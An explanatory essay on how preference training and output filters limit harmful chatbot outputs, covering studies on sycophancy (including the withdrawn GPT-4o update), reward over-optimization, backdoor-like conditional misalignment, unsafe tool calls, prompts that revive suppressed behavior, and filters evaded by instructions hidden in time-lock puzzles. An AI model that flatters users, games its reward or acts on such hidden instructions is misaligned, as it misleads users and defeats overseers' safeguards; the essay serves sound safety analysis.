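With 10 trillion tokens of pretraining data and a billion tokens of alignment data, k is 10,000. If the effect on alignment text is exactly k times larger, new data that raises the model's loss by 0.0001 bits per token on its pretraining text would raise it by 1 bit per token on its alignment text. With a loss 1 bit higher, the model gives a typical token half the probability it did before. Ji and colleagues compare the pretraining data to a stiff spring and the alignment data to a weak one, joined end to end, so that the same force stretches the weak one much further.

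"Language Models Resist Alignment" reports that performance on the alignment task fell quickly under further training, then much more slowly once the model was close to its pretrained behavior. This pattern was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

The theorem depends on some large simplifications. It describes a model that learns all the datasets together, whereas developers train on them one after another. It also requires each dataset to follow a particular statistical distribution, and it explains the loss of refusals almost entirely by the size of the datasets. Size can't be the only factor, because Gemma-7B's refusals survived harmless fine-tuning far better than Llama-2-7B's in the tests by Qi and colleagues, even though Google trained Gemma on about 6 trillion tokens and Meta trained Llama on about 2 trillion. The two companies' safety training also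 differed, so this isn't a clean test of the theory, but it is a reason not to predict the loss of refusals from dataset sizes alone.

### Attempts to remove an ability

Unlearning aims to remove knowledge directly. A developer trains the finished model until it does badly on questions about a chosen subject. But a low score could mean that the knowledge is suppressed rather than removed. Deeb and Roger (2024) tested for this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They applied unlearning to a set of facts, retrained the model on some of them, and tested it on the others, which nobody could infer from the first group. The model recovered 88% of the accuracy it had before unlearning, so the unlearning methods had mostly hidden the information.

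Developers can instead leave the material out of pretraining, so there is nothing to remove. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered text related to biological threats from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about the missing subject, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

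The models trained on filtered data lacked the dangerous information but could still use it when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Filtering the training data therefore doesn't replace an output filter.

Leaving material out of the training data also works only for outputs that depend on specialized knowledge. In the three-response example, C gives dangerous advice, which a model trained on no text about the subject would have difficulty writing. B is an insult, which a model can assemble from words it needs for ordinary conversation, and it has to understand insults to recognize one in a user's message. Making outputs like B improbable is probably the most that training can achieve without damaging the model's command of language.

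## What else changes besides the undesired outputs

An output filter doesn't change the answers it passes, but preference training can change any answer, including one about how to boil an egg. A developer can see this difference by asking harmless questions before and after applying each method. After preference training, the model may answer at a different length, in a different tone or with different facts.

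One cause is that updates for every prompt change the same weights. With a small learning rate η, a policy-gradient update on response y to prompt x changes the log-probability of another response y′ to another prompt x′ by about

η (R − b) × [∇ log P(y | x) · ∇ log P(y′ | x′)]

A training update meant to change one output leaves another unchanged, to first order, only if the gradients for the two outputs are at right angles. The model uses some of the same weights for grammar and tone when it writes an insult or a recipe, so an update meant for one will usually affect the other a little.

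The other cause is the reward. Developers want correct and useful answers, but where raters prefer something else, training follows the raters.

Most chat models have gone through supervised fine-tuning as well as RLHF, so comparing them with their base models can't show which stage caused a change. Separating the two effects requires a copy of the model saved between the stages.

### Better answers to new requests

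Developers want many of these changes. A filter can't write a good answer to replace a bad one it withholds, and it couldn't have made Llama's base model stop after naming the president.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured such gains in Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish a copy after each training stage. The base model solved 56% of a set of school mathematics problems per attempt, and the final reasoning model solved 93%. Given 16 attempts at each problem, both solved at least 94%, so training mainly made the model reliable at something it could already do. A program with the answer key could get a similar result from the base model by rejecting wrong drafts, but people who ask questions rarely have one. In creative writing, where no key exists, an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base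 model's in over 97% of comparisons.

These gains come from supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning together. Versions of Olmo trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, with no reward for creative writing, won only about half of the story comparisons. The improvement in stories therefore depended on the examples used in supervised fine-tuning or the preferences used in DPO.

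Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning and best-of-N sampling in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They found that RLHF generalized better than supervised fine-tuning to inputs unlike the training data, but made outputs less varied.

This generalization also has some theoretical support. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove an upper limit on the gap between performance on training data and on new data. The limit is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, so four times as many examples halve it. The proof assumes that the training data cover the relevant features and that the reward model is linear, whereas real reward models are large neural networks.

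Generalization also lets a model refuse requests that its training didn't include. This probably helps explain why Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no harmful answers in Qi and colleagues' tests, although its supervised fine-tuning may also have contributed.

A filter's classifier can also recognize new kinds of harmful text, but the filter can only block or replace that text. A trained model can decline part of a request and help with the rest. If someone asks how to destroy a wasps' nest with a homemade explosive, the model can refuse to explain how to make the explosive and suggest calling a pest controller.

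### Less variety

Karouzos and colleagues also measured how much the answers differed from one another. They drew 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks, converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and averaged the distances between the lists. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety:

| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety retained |
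|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Chat model | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | | | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest loss of variety in the first two versions. The reasoning model learned from about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, while the chat model's examples came from more sources. The chat model also started from the reasoning model's fine-tuned weights, so its figure of −38 includes some recovery. How much DPO reduced variety depended on how much variety remained after earlier training.

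The reinforcement learning in this study used automatic checks, and AI models helped produce the DPO comparisons, so the results can't isolate the effect of human feedback. Kirk and colleagues' experiment is closer to RLHF.

The reweighting formula shows how preference training can reduce variety even among good answers. Suppose two story openings are equally likely under the reference model, but one gets a reward 0.5 higher because of raters' tastes. At the optimum, that opening is 2.7 times as likely as the other when β is 0.5, and 148 times as likely when β is 0.1. A filter that accepts both openings leaves them equally likely.

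Some of the lost variety consists of wrong answers that the model no longer gives. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 38% of the drop remained on a test of basic programming and 83% on a test of following formatting instructions. The loss matters more for stories. By one measure, 16 stories from the base model contained the equivalent of 6.9 distinct ones, compared with about 2.6 after training.

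### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Sycophancy is agreement or flattery that a user's message doesn't deserve. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. VentureBeat (2025) reported that ChatGPT had praised almost any idea and supported delusions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changes to memory, and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

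As an example with invented numbers, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 2 and a flattering one 1, while the clicks score them 0 and 3. On the main signal alone, the honest answer leads by 1 point, so with β at 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the honest answer against the flattering one by 7.4. If the clicks make up 30% of the total, the honest answer scores 1.4 and the flattering one 1.6. Training then multiplies those odds by 0.67, which makes flattery more likely.

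Automated tests before the launch looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new model. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and went ahead. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had convinced the company that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

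The new system prompt reduced the problem without changing the weights. To undo the training, OpenAI had to replace the model, which meant losing the rest of the update too. If a filter had caused the problem, the company could have switched it off and kept the model. A filter would also have been a poor remedy, because praise contains no forbidden material and filtering it would require judging whether the user deserved it.

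OpenAI's explanation, which it called an early assessment, doesn't separate the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes. Fortune (2025) described the system prompt as another possible cause. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had extracted the prompts from before and after the rollback and found differences that might explain the flattery. But OpenAI had rewritten the prompt to reduce the flattery, so differences alone don't show that the old prompt caused it.

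### How preferences can teach agreement

Well before the GPT-4o update, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) reported sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" examined whether raters encourage sycophancy, using 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's data. GPT-4 labeled the responses on 23 features, such as truthfulness, and a statistical model estimated how each one affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response raters preferred, although truthfulness helped as well. No single feature changed the probability that a response was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.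 Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so earlier training had probably contributed.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) adds that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. In Anthropic's data, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on pairs of responses, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which collects judgments from five countries. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. But when users made invalid moral claims, Chatbot Arena's voters favored agreement by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters leaned slightly against it.

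AI raters can also introduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values that seemed likely to cause it, such as supportiveness, and asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for them without mentioning sycophancy. One set rewarded responses that "validate their views". The researchers then trained separate versions of a small Llama model on instructions that emphasized or suppressed each value. The versions trained to emphasize a value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained to suppress it. Results for 20 random values were mixed.

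The prompt can also increase inappropriate agreement without further training. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question raised it by about 7 points on average across 14 models.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes a model more likely to agree with a false claim. Let p be the probability of agreeing under the reference model. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over agreeing answers, and m₀ the average over correcting ones. At the optimum,

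change in p = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Suppose p is 0.3, agreeing answers score 1, correcting answers score 0.5 and β is 0.5. The probability of agreeing then rises from 30% to 54%. If p starts at 0.01, it rises only to 2.7%, so a model that already reliably corrects the mistake changes little.

Training can increase agreement even when corrections have a higher average reward. Suppose 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and 1% score 4, for an average of 0.04, while all corrections score 0.5. Let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of exp(reward/β) for agreeing answers and corrections. With β at 2, m₁ is 1.06 and m₀ is 1.28, so agreement falls. With β at 0.5, m₁ is 30.8 and m₀ is 2.7, so agreement rises, because the few answers that score 4 now account for most of m₁.

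Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score answers to many questions that contained a user's mistake. For each question, they scored 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers had a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. As N grew, best-of-N sampling with the same reward made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others.

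### Truthfulness, bias, privacy and ethics

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained four models with 1.4 to 7 billion weights on about 100,000 of Anthropic's comparisons. They used the preferred responses for supervised fine-tuning, then trained separate copies with PPO and DPO and tested the models at each stage:

| Test | Change from the original model | Stage mainly responsible |
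|---|---|---|
| Failing to recognize immoral acts | Down from 56.8% to about 39% | Both |
| Agreeing with stereotypes | Up from under 40% to over 80% | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Choosing true answers | Down 25% | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Revealing private information | Up 12% | PPO and DPO |
| Writing toxic text | No clear change | The stages roughly canceled out |

The toxicity result shows that the training stages can have opposite effects. About 5.7% of the preferred responses were highly toxic, and supervised fine-tuning taught the models to imitate them. A larger share of the rejected responses, 8.6%, were highly toxic, so PPO and DPO brought toxicity back down.

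The ethics and stereotype results may both come from the models saying "yes" more often. The ethics test asked whether an act was immoral, and every act was, so "yes" was always correct. In the stereotype test, "yes" always counted as bias. A model that said "yes" more often would therefore do better on the first test and worse on the second. Li and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness made the models more inclined to agree, which could explain the rise in bias. Adding harmless acts to the ethics test would show whether moral judgment had also improved.

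These were small, older models, and the data had no labels for truth or privacy. More recent evidence also points to a conflict between pleasing users and being accurate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 *Nature* paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, describes two other drawbacks. A base model's probabilities often match how frequently it is right, and RLHF can weaken that match. RLHF can also reduce the model's other abilities, a loss known as the alignment tax. Continuing some of the base model's original training during RLHF substantially reduces this loss.

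### When the score rises and quality falls

More training against the same reward model can eventually make answers worse, a problem called reward over-optimization. At first, the model learns to produce responses that people like and the reward model scores highly, so score and quality rise together. Later, it learns to produce responses that the reward model scores higher than they deserve, and the score keeps rising while quality falls.

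Suppose the reference model writes ordinary answers 89.9% of the time, with a score and a true quality of 0. It writes good answers 10% of the time, with a score and quality of 2. The remaining 0.1% are confident answers with invented references, which score 4 but have a quality of −2. The reweighting formula gives these averages:

| | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.20 |
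| β = 2 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| β = 1 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| β = 0.5 | 2.45 | 0.53 |
| β = 0.25 | 3.93 | −1.87 |

A developer who watched only the score would see steady improvement, even though about 97% of the answers would contain invented references with β at 0.25. The KL penalty limits the damage, but the best value of β depends on errors the score doesn't show.

Many developers therefore repeat the process, collecting judgments of the model's new responses, retraining the reward model on them, and then training the language model again. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that these rounds can reinforce errors as well as correct them. The reward model learns from responses the language model writes, so the language model influences its own future scores. Standard methods don't account for this influence because they treat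 the current reward model as fixed.

They calculate what the training would maximize if it took that influence into account:

effective reward = r(x, y) + g · I(x, y)

Here I is the change in the reward model's parameters from giving this response slightly more weight in retraining, and g is the direction of parameter change that raises the average score. In the simplest case, the reward model learns to predict a response's true value U, and I is proportional to U − r. If the response is overrated, retraining lowers its score and the scores of similar responses. The second term is then typically negative, which discourages the language model from exploiting the error.

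Without that term, the language model can increasingly produce overrated responses, and retraining on them can preserve the errors. Gauthier and colleagues call this alignment collapse. In small experiments, it was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people valued. They approximated the missing term with a penalty, which gave better-aligned responses than standard repeated RLHF on Llama-3.2-1B. Their proofs assume that the reward model's loss has a single minimum, which is generally untrue of neural networks. They also haven't shown that the penalty works on models as large as those companies deploy.

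The correction also depends on feedback that reflects a response's true value. If raters prefer flattery, a reward model that scores flattery highly is predicting their judgments accurately, so retraining it on more of those judgments won't lower that score.

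## What assurance preference training gives

A company that has trained a chatbot on human preferences may want to promise users that it won't give dangerous advice. The word "guarantee" can cover four promises of very different strength. Here they are for C, the dangerous answer in the three-response example:

| Promise | Does preference training support it? |
|---|---|
| Lower average rate: on requests like those in training, the model writes C less often | Yes, if the reward model scores C low enough and training gets near its optimum |
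| Limited drift: the model's output probabilities stay close to the reference model's | Yes, on average over the training prompts, if training includes a KL penalty |
| A bound for every input: no request makes the model write C more than, say, once in a million times | No |
| Impossibility: the model can't write C | No |

### Lower averages and limited drift

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, work out how much reward the optimal model, P*, gains on any one prompt:

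gain in average reward = β × [ KL(P* ‖ P_ref) + KL(P_ref ‖ P*) ]

In the example with β at 0.5, the two divergences are 0.64 and 2.12, so the average score rises by 1.38, from 0.60 to 1.98. A divergence can't be negative, so the optimum never scores below the reference model on average. In tests on safety and summarization, PPO and a related algorithm fell well short of the optimal gain, while best-of-N sampling came close to it.

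A higher average score means fewer Cs only if the reward model gives C low scores. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that the harm from wrong scores grows as β shrinks. The settings that in theory make C rarest therefore rely most on the reward model. Averaging several reward models reduces errors that differ between them, but it can't correct a mistake that all of them learned from the same raters.

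A low average rate can also hide a prompt on which the model often writes C. Suppose a model writes C once in a million times on each of 9,999 prompts and half the time on one other. Its average rate across all the prompts is about one in 20,000. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) explains that models remain prone to highly undesirable outputs on a small set of rare inputs because training minimizes an expected loss, to which those inputs contribute almost nothing.

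The KL penalty supports the promise of limited drift. The reference model pays no penalty, so a trained model that does at least as well on J can't have paid more in penalty than it gained in reward:

KL(P ‖ P_ref) ≤ (highest reward − reference model's average reward) / β

In the example, the limit is (2 − 0.6) / 0.5 = 2.8, and the actual divergence is 0.64. Even a small divergence allows large changes in the probability of rare outputs. With a divergence of 0.64, an output's probability could rise from one in a million to about 6%. The limit also applies only to prompts used in training, because the software computes the penalty only on those.

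### Why the stronger promises fail

How often a trained model writes C depends on the request. In the earlier example, a different wording raised the rate from one in 7,500 to about one in four. Bounding this rate for every input would require knowing how the model behaves on all of them, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens.

Impossibility fails because training never brings a token's probability all the way to zero.

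Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, make a stronger claim. They prove that, for models of a certain form, some prompt always brings a suppressed behavior back. They score each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for a behavior such as honesty, and write the model's distribution over whole texts as a mixture:

P = α × P_bad + (1 − α) × P_good

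If α is one in a million, the model writes as if each text had a one-in-a-million chance of coming entirely from the bad component. The proof needs two assumptions about that component. Its average score must stay at or below some negative number γ, whatever text comes before. The average KL divergence between its next-sentence distribution and the good component's must also stay above some positive number d, however long the text gets, so that the two remain distinguishable.

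A prompt changes the weights of the two components by Bayes' rule. After a text s,

odds of bad to good = α / (1 − α) × P_bad(s) / P_good(s)

Text that is typical of the bad component adds more than d per sentence, on average, to the logarithm of these odds. A small α means that the odds start low, but enough text can make up for any starting point. The theorem concludes that for every ε above zero there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + ε, and that the prompt needs at most this many sentences:

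[ log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4 ] / d

Wolf and colleagues estimate from experiments with Llama models that log(1/α) is 18 to 30 and d is 5 to 20. With ε at 0.1, the limit is then about one to seven sentences. Because the limit depends on the logarithm of α, making the bad component a million times rarer adds fewer than three sentences when d is 5, and less than one when d is 20. Best-of-N sampling adds (log N)/d, which is at most 1.4 sentences for a thousand drafts. If the assumptions hold, a large improvement in the average rate gives very little protection against the worst input.

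### How realistic the assumptions are

The theorem applies only to models with a component that stays bad from one sentence to the next, so it doesn't show that a prompt can bring out every behavior with a positive probability. Suppose a model ignores everything before the current sentence and writes a bad one 0.01% of the time. This model has no such component, and no prompt can make its bad sentences more likely.

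There is some reason to think real models contain something like P_bad, since a language model learns from many sources, some of them consistently abusive or dishonest, and tends to continue a text in the manner in which it began. But this is a strong assumption, because the component has to behave badly after every possible text, including a polite request to stop.

Nobody can extract such a component from a model, so Wolf and colleagues substituted a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat that they had fine-tuned to behave badly. The original chat model's behavior then deteriorated with longer prompts roughly as the theory predicts. That supports the theory, but the behaviors came from a set of statements about personality and politics, and the accuracy of the estimates of α and d depends on how closely the copy resembles the component. The theorem also covers only the next sentence. A useful answer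 about a dangerous subject may need many correct sentences, and a model that writes one bad sentence may still refuse or make mistakes later.

When Wolf and colleagues ran the same experiment on a pretrained Llama model, d was about five times smaller than in the chat model. They conjecture that RLHF may make bad behavior rarer, which would lower α, but also more distinct, which would raise d. A larger d shortens the prompt in the formula, so it would work against the effect of a lower α.

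The theorem is a strong reason not to promise a bound for every input. It doesn't prove that a particular deployed model fails, because nobody has shown that any deployed model meets the assumptions.

### What testing can establish

A developer can also measure the rate of C directly. If the model writes C with probability p, then n independent tests find no failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that still gives a clean result 5% of the time is

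1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

So if n tests find no failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. This table shows that bound, along with the chance that a model that writes C once in 7,500 times would pass every test:

| Tests | Upper bound if none fails | Chance that this model passes them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 88% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 27% |
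| 100,000 | 1 in 33,333 | Below 0.001% |

This model has an 88% chance of passing 1,000 tests without writing C, but it would write C about 1,330 times in 10 million requests. It would take 3 billion tests without a failure to support a claim that the rate is below one in a billion.

If no test fails, the result can't show whether C is possible. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the standard exact method for confidence intervals then puts the lower limit on the failure probability at zero.

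The tests must also be independent draws from the requests that users will make. A thousand responses to ten prompts provide a lot of evidence about those ten prompts but little about others. One response is also not enough to show that a prompt is safe. According to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), some prompts produce a harmful output only after 10,000 or more samples. If a prompt produces harmful outputs at a rate of one in 10,000, a hundred samples will contain none 99% of the time.

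*Estimating Rare Events* describes a method that needs fewer samples. It divides a rare event into stages and multiplies their probabilities. If a one-in-a-billion event can be divided into nine stages, each with a probability of one in ten, a modest number of samples at each stage is enough to estimate the event's probability. However, this estimate doesn't come with the guarantee of the 3/n bound.

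### Forecasting failures from small tests

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict how bad the worst request will be in a deployment much larger than the test. For each test prompt they measure the probability of the unwanted output, even when it is far too small for the output to appear in an ordinary test. They found that as the number of prompts n grows, the highest of these probabilities, p, tends to follow

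− log p = K / n^c

where K and c are constants that they fit to the ten highest values in the test.

Suppose the worst of 100 prompts produces the output once in 100 million (10^8) tries, and the worst of 1,000 once in a million (10^6). The exponent has fallen from 8 to 6, which is the same as multiplying it by 0.75. The formula multiplies it by 0.75 again for each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, so it falls to 4.5 for 10,000 prompts and about 3.4 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts would then produce the output about once in 2,400 tries, although the developer never saw it in the test.

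The main experiments used requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to predict the worst result among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of models and test sizes, including smaller tests, 72% were that close. Forecasts that were too low would give a developer false confidence. They made up 34% of the total, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

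A developer can use these results to predict that a larger launch will probably produce failures, but the estimates could be off by a factor of ten, so they are a poor basis for promising that it won't. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one exact sentence, because software can compute that without sampling. A real answer could be worded in many ways. The predictions extended to at most about a thousand times the size of the test, while popular chatbots answer billions of requests. Jones and colleagues also assumed that users send the same kinds of prompts as the test contains, but attackers who adapt to the model won't do that.

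### Behavior outside the training conditions

Models increasingly work as agents that call software tools to send money or look up records, but their refusal training may have consisted mostly of chat. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether refusals carry over from chat to tool use. The researchers wrote 384 harmful requests in matching versions, one for chat and others for a model with tools. Software marked a tool call as unsafe if, for example, it asked for protected data or left a required authorization blank.

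| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Share of those that led to an unsafe tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

Command R looks safest partly because it rarely uses tools. It called one on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. Adding safety reminders to the system prompt lowered Gemma's rate of unsafe calls from 25% to 3%, but Qwen's only from 63% to 39%.

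The comparison is imperfect because the tool versions of the requests named specific tools, so they differed from the chat versions in wording as well as setting. The models had also been through several kinds of training, so the result can't show what preference training alone contributed. It does show that a model's refusal rate in chat can differ greatly from its refusal rate when it uses tools.

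Other evidence, however, suggests that refusals can spread from chat to tools. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes a pilot that fine-tuned models on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 harmless ones, with no tool calls in the data. On new requests, harmful tool calls fell by 20 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B, 55 in Hermes-3 and 62 in Mistral-Nemo-12B. The training also reduced harmless tool use in a smaller Llama model. The pilot had one training run per model, and its results suggest that developers can't predict the size of the effect without testing.

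Training a model in the setting where it will be used may be more dependable. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), models that received safety training as agents kept 84% of the improvement after further training for helpfulness.

The style of a prompt can matter too. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on computer code with hidden security flaws, which is known to make models give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They then trained it on 10,000 examples of good chat behavior, and the harmful answers to ordinary questions almost disappeared. When the system prompt asked for answers in the format of a coding task, harmful answers were ten times as common, at 0.41%. The ratio is very uncertain because, with eight questions, 100 answers to each and three training runs, it compares about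 ten harmful answers with one.

Another of their experiments gives much firmer evidence. Models trained on a mixture of 90% flawed code and 10% good chat gave harmful answers less than 0.4% of the time on the ordinary questions and 25% of the time with the coding format. These experiments all used supervised fine-tuning, but Dubiński and colleagues mention that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found context-dependent misalignment in a model that had gone through RLHF.

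### Holding filters to the same standard

An output filter guarantees that the model doesn't drift, because it leaves the model unchanged. A list of banned words can also make some outputs impossible, which preference training can't do, but only outputs that contain the exact words on the list.

A classifier that judges meaning makes mistakes, so developers have to measure its error rate, and the same limits apply to what a test can show. Cunningham and colleagues' final system had one serious breach in 198,000 attempts. The 95% upper bound on the breach rate would be about one in 42,000 if those attempts were independent, but they weren't, because attackers learn from their failures.

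Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, ask whether a good enough filter could work for every model. They prove that it couldn't, provided that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that anyone can solve with enough time but nobody can solve quickly. The best-known puzzle starts with a number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time:

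solution = r^(2^t) mod n

Here n is the product of two large secret primes. Cryptographers believe that without the primes there is no way to skip steps or split them among many computers. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut that needs only a few thousand multiplications for a 2,048-bit n, even if t is a trillion.

Ball and colleagues' main theorem is about filters that read prompts. They construct a model that can recover and follow an instruction hidden in a puzzle, and the prompt containing the puzzle looks like ordinary text. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle in the time it has, so it can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one. The speed gap is realistic, because developers want filters that need far less computation than the model. The model itself is unrealistic, and Ball and colleagues accept that its behavior may be contrived,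 but they reply that in cryptography, weaknesses that once looked artificial have later led to real attacks.

The theorem about output filters holds even when the filter has more time to run than the model. For any model, there is a second model and a standard of harm such that the second model's outputs are harmful, but no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's. The harm is again hidden in a puzzle, which this time takes exponentially longer to solve than the model takes to run.

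That makes the result less worrying for something like C. Dangerous advice can hurt people only if someone can understand and follow it, and a filter with the same knowledge and time could in principle interpret it too. The theorem is more relevant to outputs whose consequences are hard to foresee, such as Ball and colleagues' example of a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients.

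They conclude that safety can't come from filters with no access to a model's inner workings. Anthropic's probe has some access, so the theorem about prompt filters doesn't directly apply to it. Like Wolf and colleagues' theorem, these results show that failures must exist under certain assumptions, but not how often users would encounter them.

### Combining training and a filter

When a developer uses both, C reaches a user only if the model writes it and the filter then misses it:

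P(user sees C) = P(trained model writes C) × P(filter misses C, given that the trained model wrote it)

With β at 0.5, the trained model writes about 1,330 Cs in 10 million requests. A filter that misses 1% of them would let about 13 reach users, a hundredth as many as with training alone. If the same filter screened the reference model, 20,000 would reach users.

The calculation assumes that the filter's misses are independent of the model's failures. A developer may have measured the 1% on typical examples of C, but the Cs that remain after training may not be typical. Suppose 2% of the reference model's Cs use disguised wording, and both the reward model and the filter have trouble recognizing it:

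| | Plain Cs | Disguised Cs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model writes | 1,960,000 | 40,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Filter misses | 0.1% | 45% | 1% |
| Trained model writes | 330 | 1,000 | 1,330 |
| Users see, with training and filter | 0.3 | 450 | 450 |

In these invented figures, the filter still misses 1% of the reference model's Cs but a third of the trained model's, so users see about 450 Cs instead of 13.

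A developer could easily base the reward model and the classifier on similar language models and the same written rules, so the two are likely to make mistakes on the same text. Attackers make the problem worse because they keep the prompts that work and abandon the rest. That may be why safety training did so little against the prompts from Anthropic's bounty program.

These are reasons to expect the failures to overlap, but we can't tell from them how large the overlap is. It could also be smaller than chance would produce if the developer trains the filter specifically on the model's remaining failures. Without a measurement, the number of Cs that reach users could be anywhere from zero to 1,330.

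To measure the overlap, the developer has to test the filter on Cs that the trained model itself writes. If the filter catches all of 300 such Cs, the 3/n rule supports a miss rate below 1%. If the model writes one C in every 7,500 responses, collecting 300 takes about 2.25 million responses.

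## How deployed systems combine trained behaviour and filters

The trained model is only one of several components that handle a request to a commercial chatbot. OpenAI, for example, defends against computer attacks by combining refusals trained into the model, classifiers placed around it, and later detection of misuse. Any of these can be the reason a user doesn't get an answer.

### One request, step by step

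Suppose a user has a program only in compiled form, without the source code its programmers wrote, and asks an assistant to find a security flaw in it. The user may be checking software their company bought, or planning a break-in. A typical product handles the request in these steps:

| Step | What it can do to the answer | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Input check | Stop the request or send it to another model | The company that runs the service |
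| System prompt | Make a refusal or a cautious answer more likely | The company in its own app, outside developers in theirs |
| Trained model | Answer, answer in part or decline | The company, by training, and anyone who has the weights |
| Output check | Cut off or replace the answer | The company that runs the service |
| Account monitoring | Restrict the user's later requests, usually too late for this one | The company that runs the service |

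The steps can overlap. Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, screens computer security requests with a probe on the model's activations and then a classifier, as in the company's 2026 filters. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the rules allow users to look for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, because attackers search compiled programs more often. The classifiers should therefore stop a request to find flaws in a compiled program, even if the user's reasons are good. On most interfaces, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, then answers instead.

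The system prompt can matter a great deal. Anthropic tested its models on harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, with the additional production safeguards switched off. It ran the tests once without a system prompt, as an outside developer might use the model, and once with the prompt from its own app, claude.ai. This is the share of responses that counted as harmful:

| Model | No system prompt | claude.ai prompt |
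|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% |

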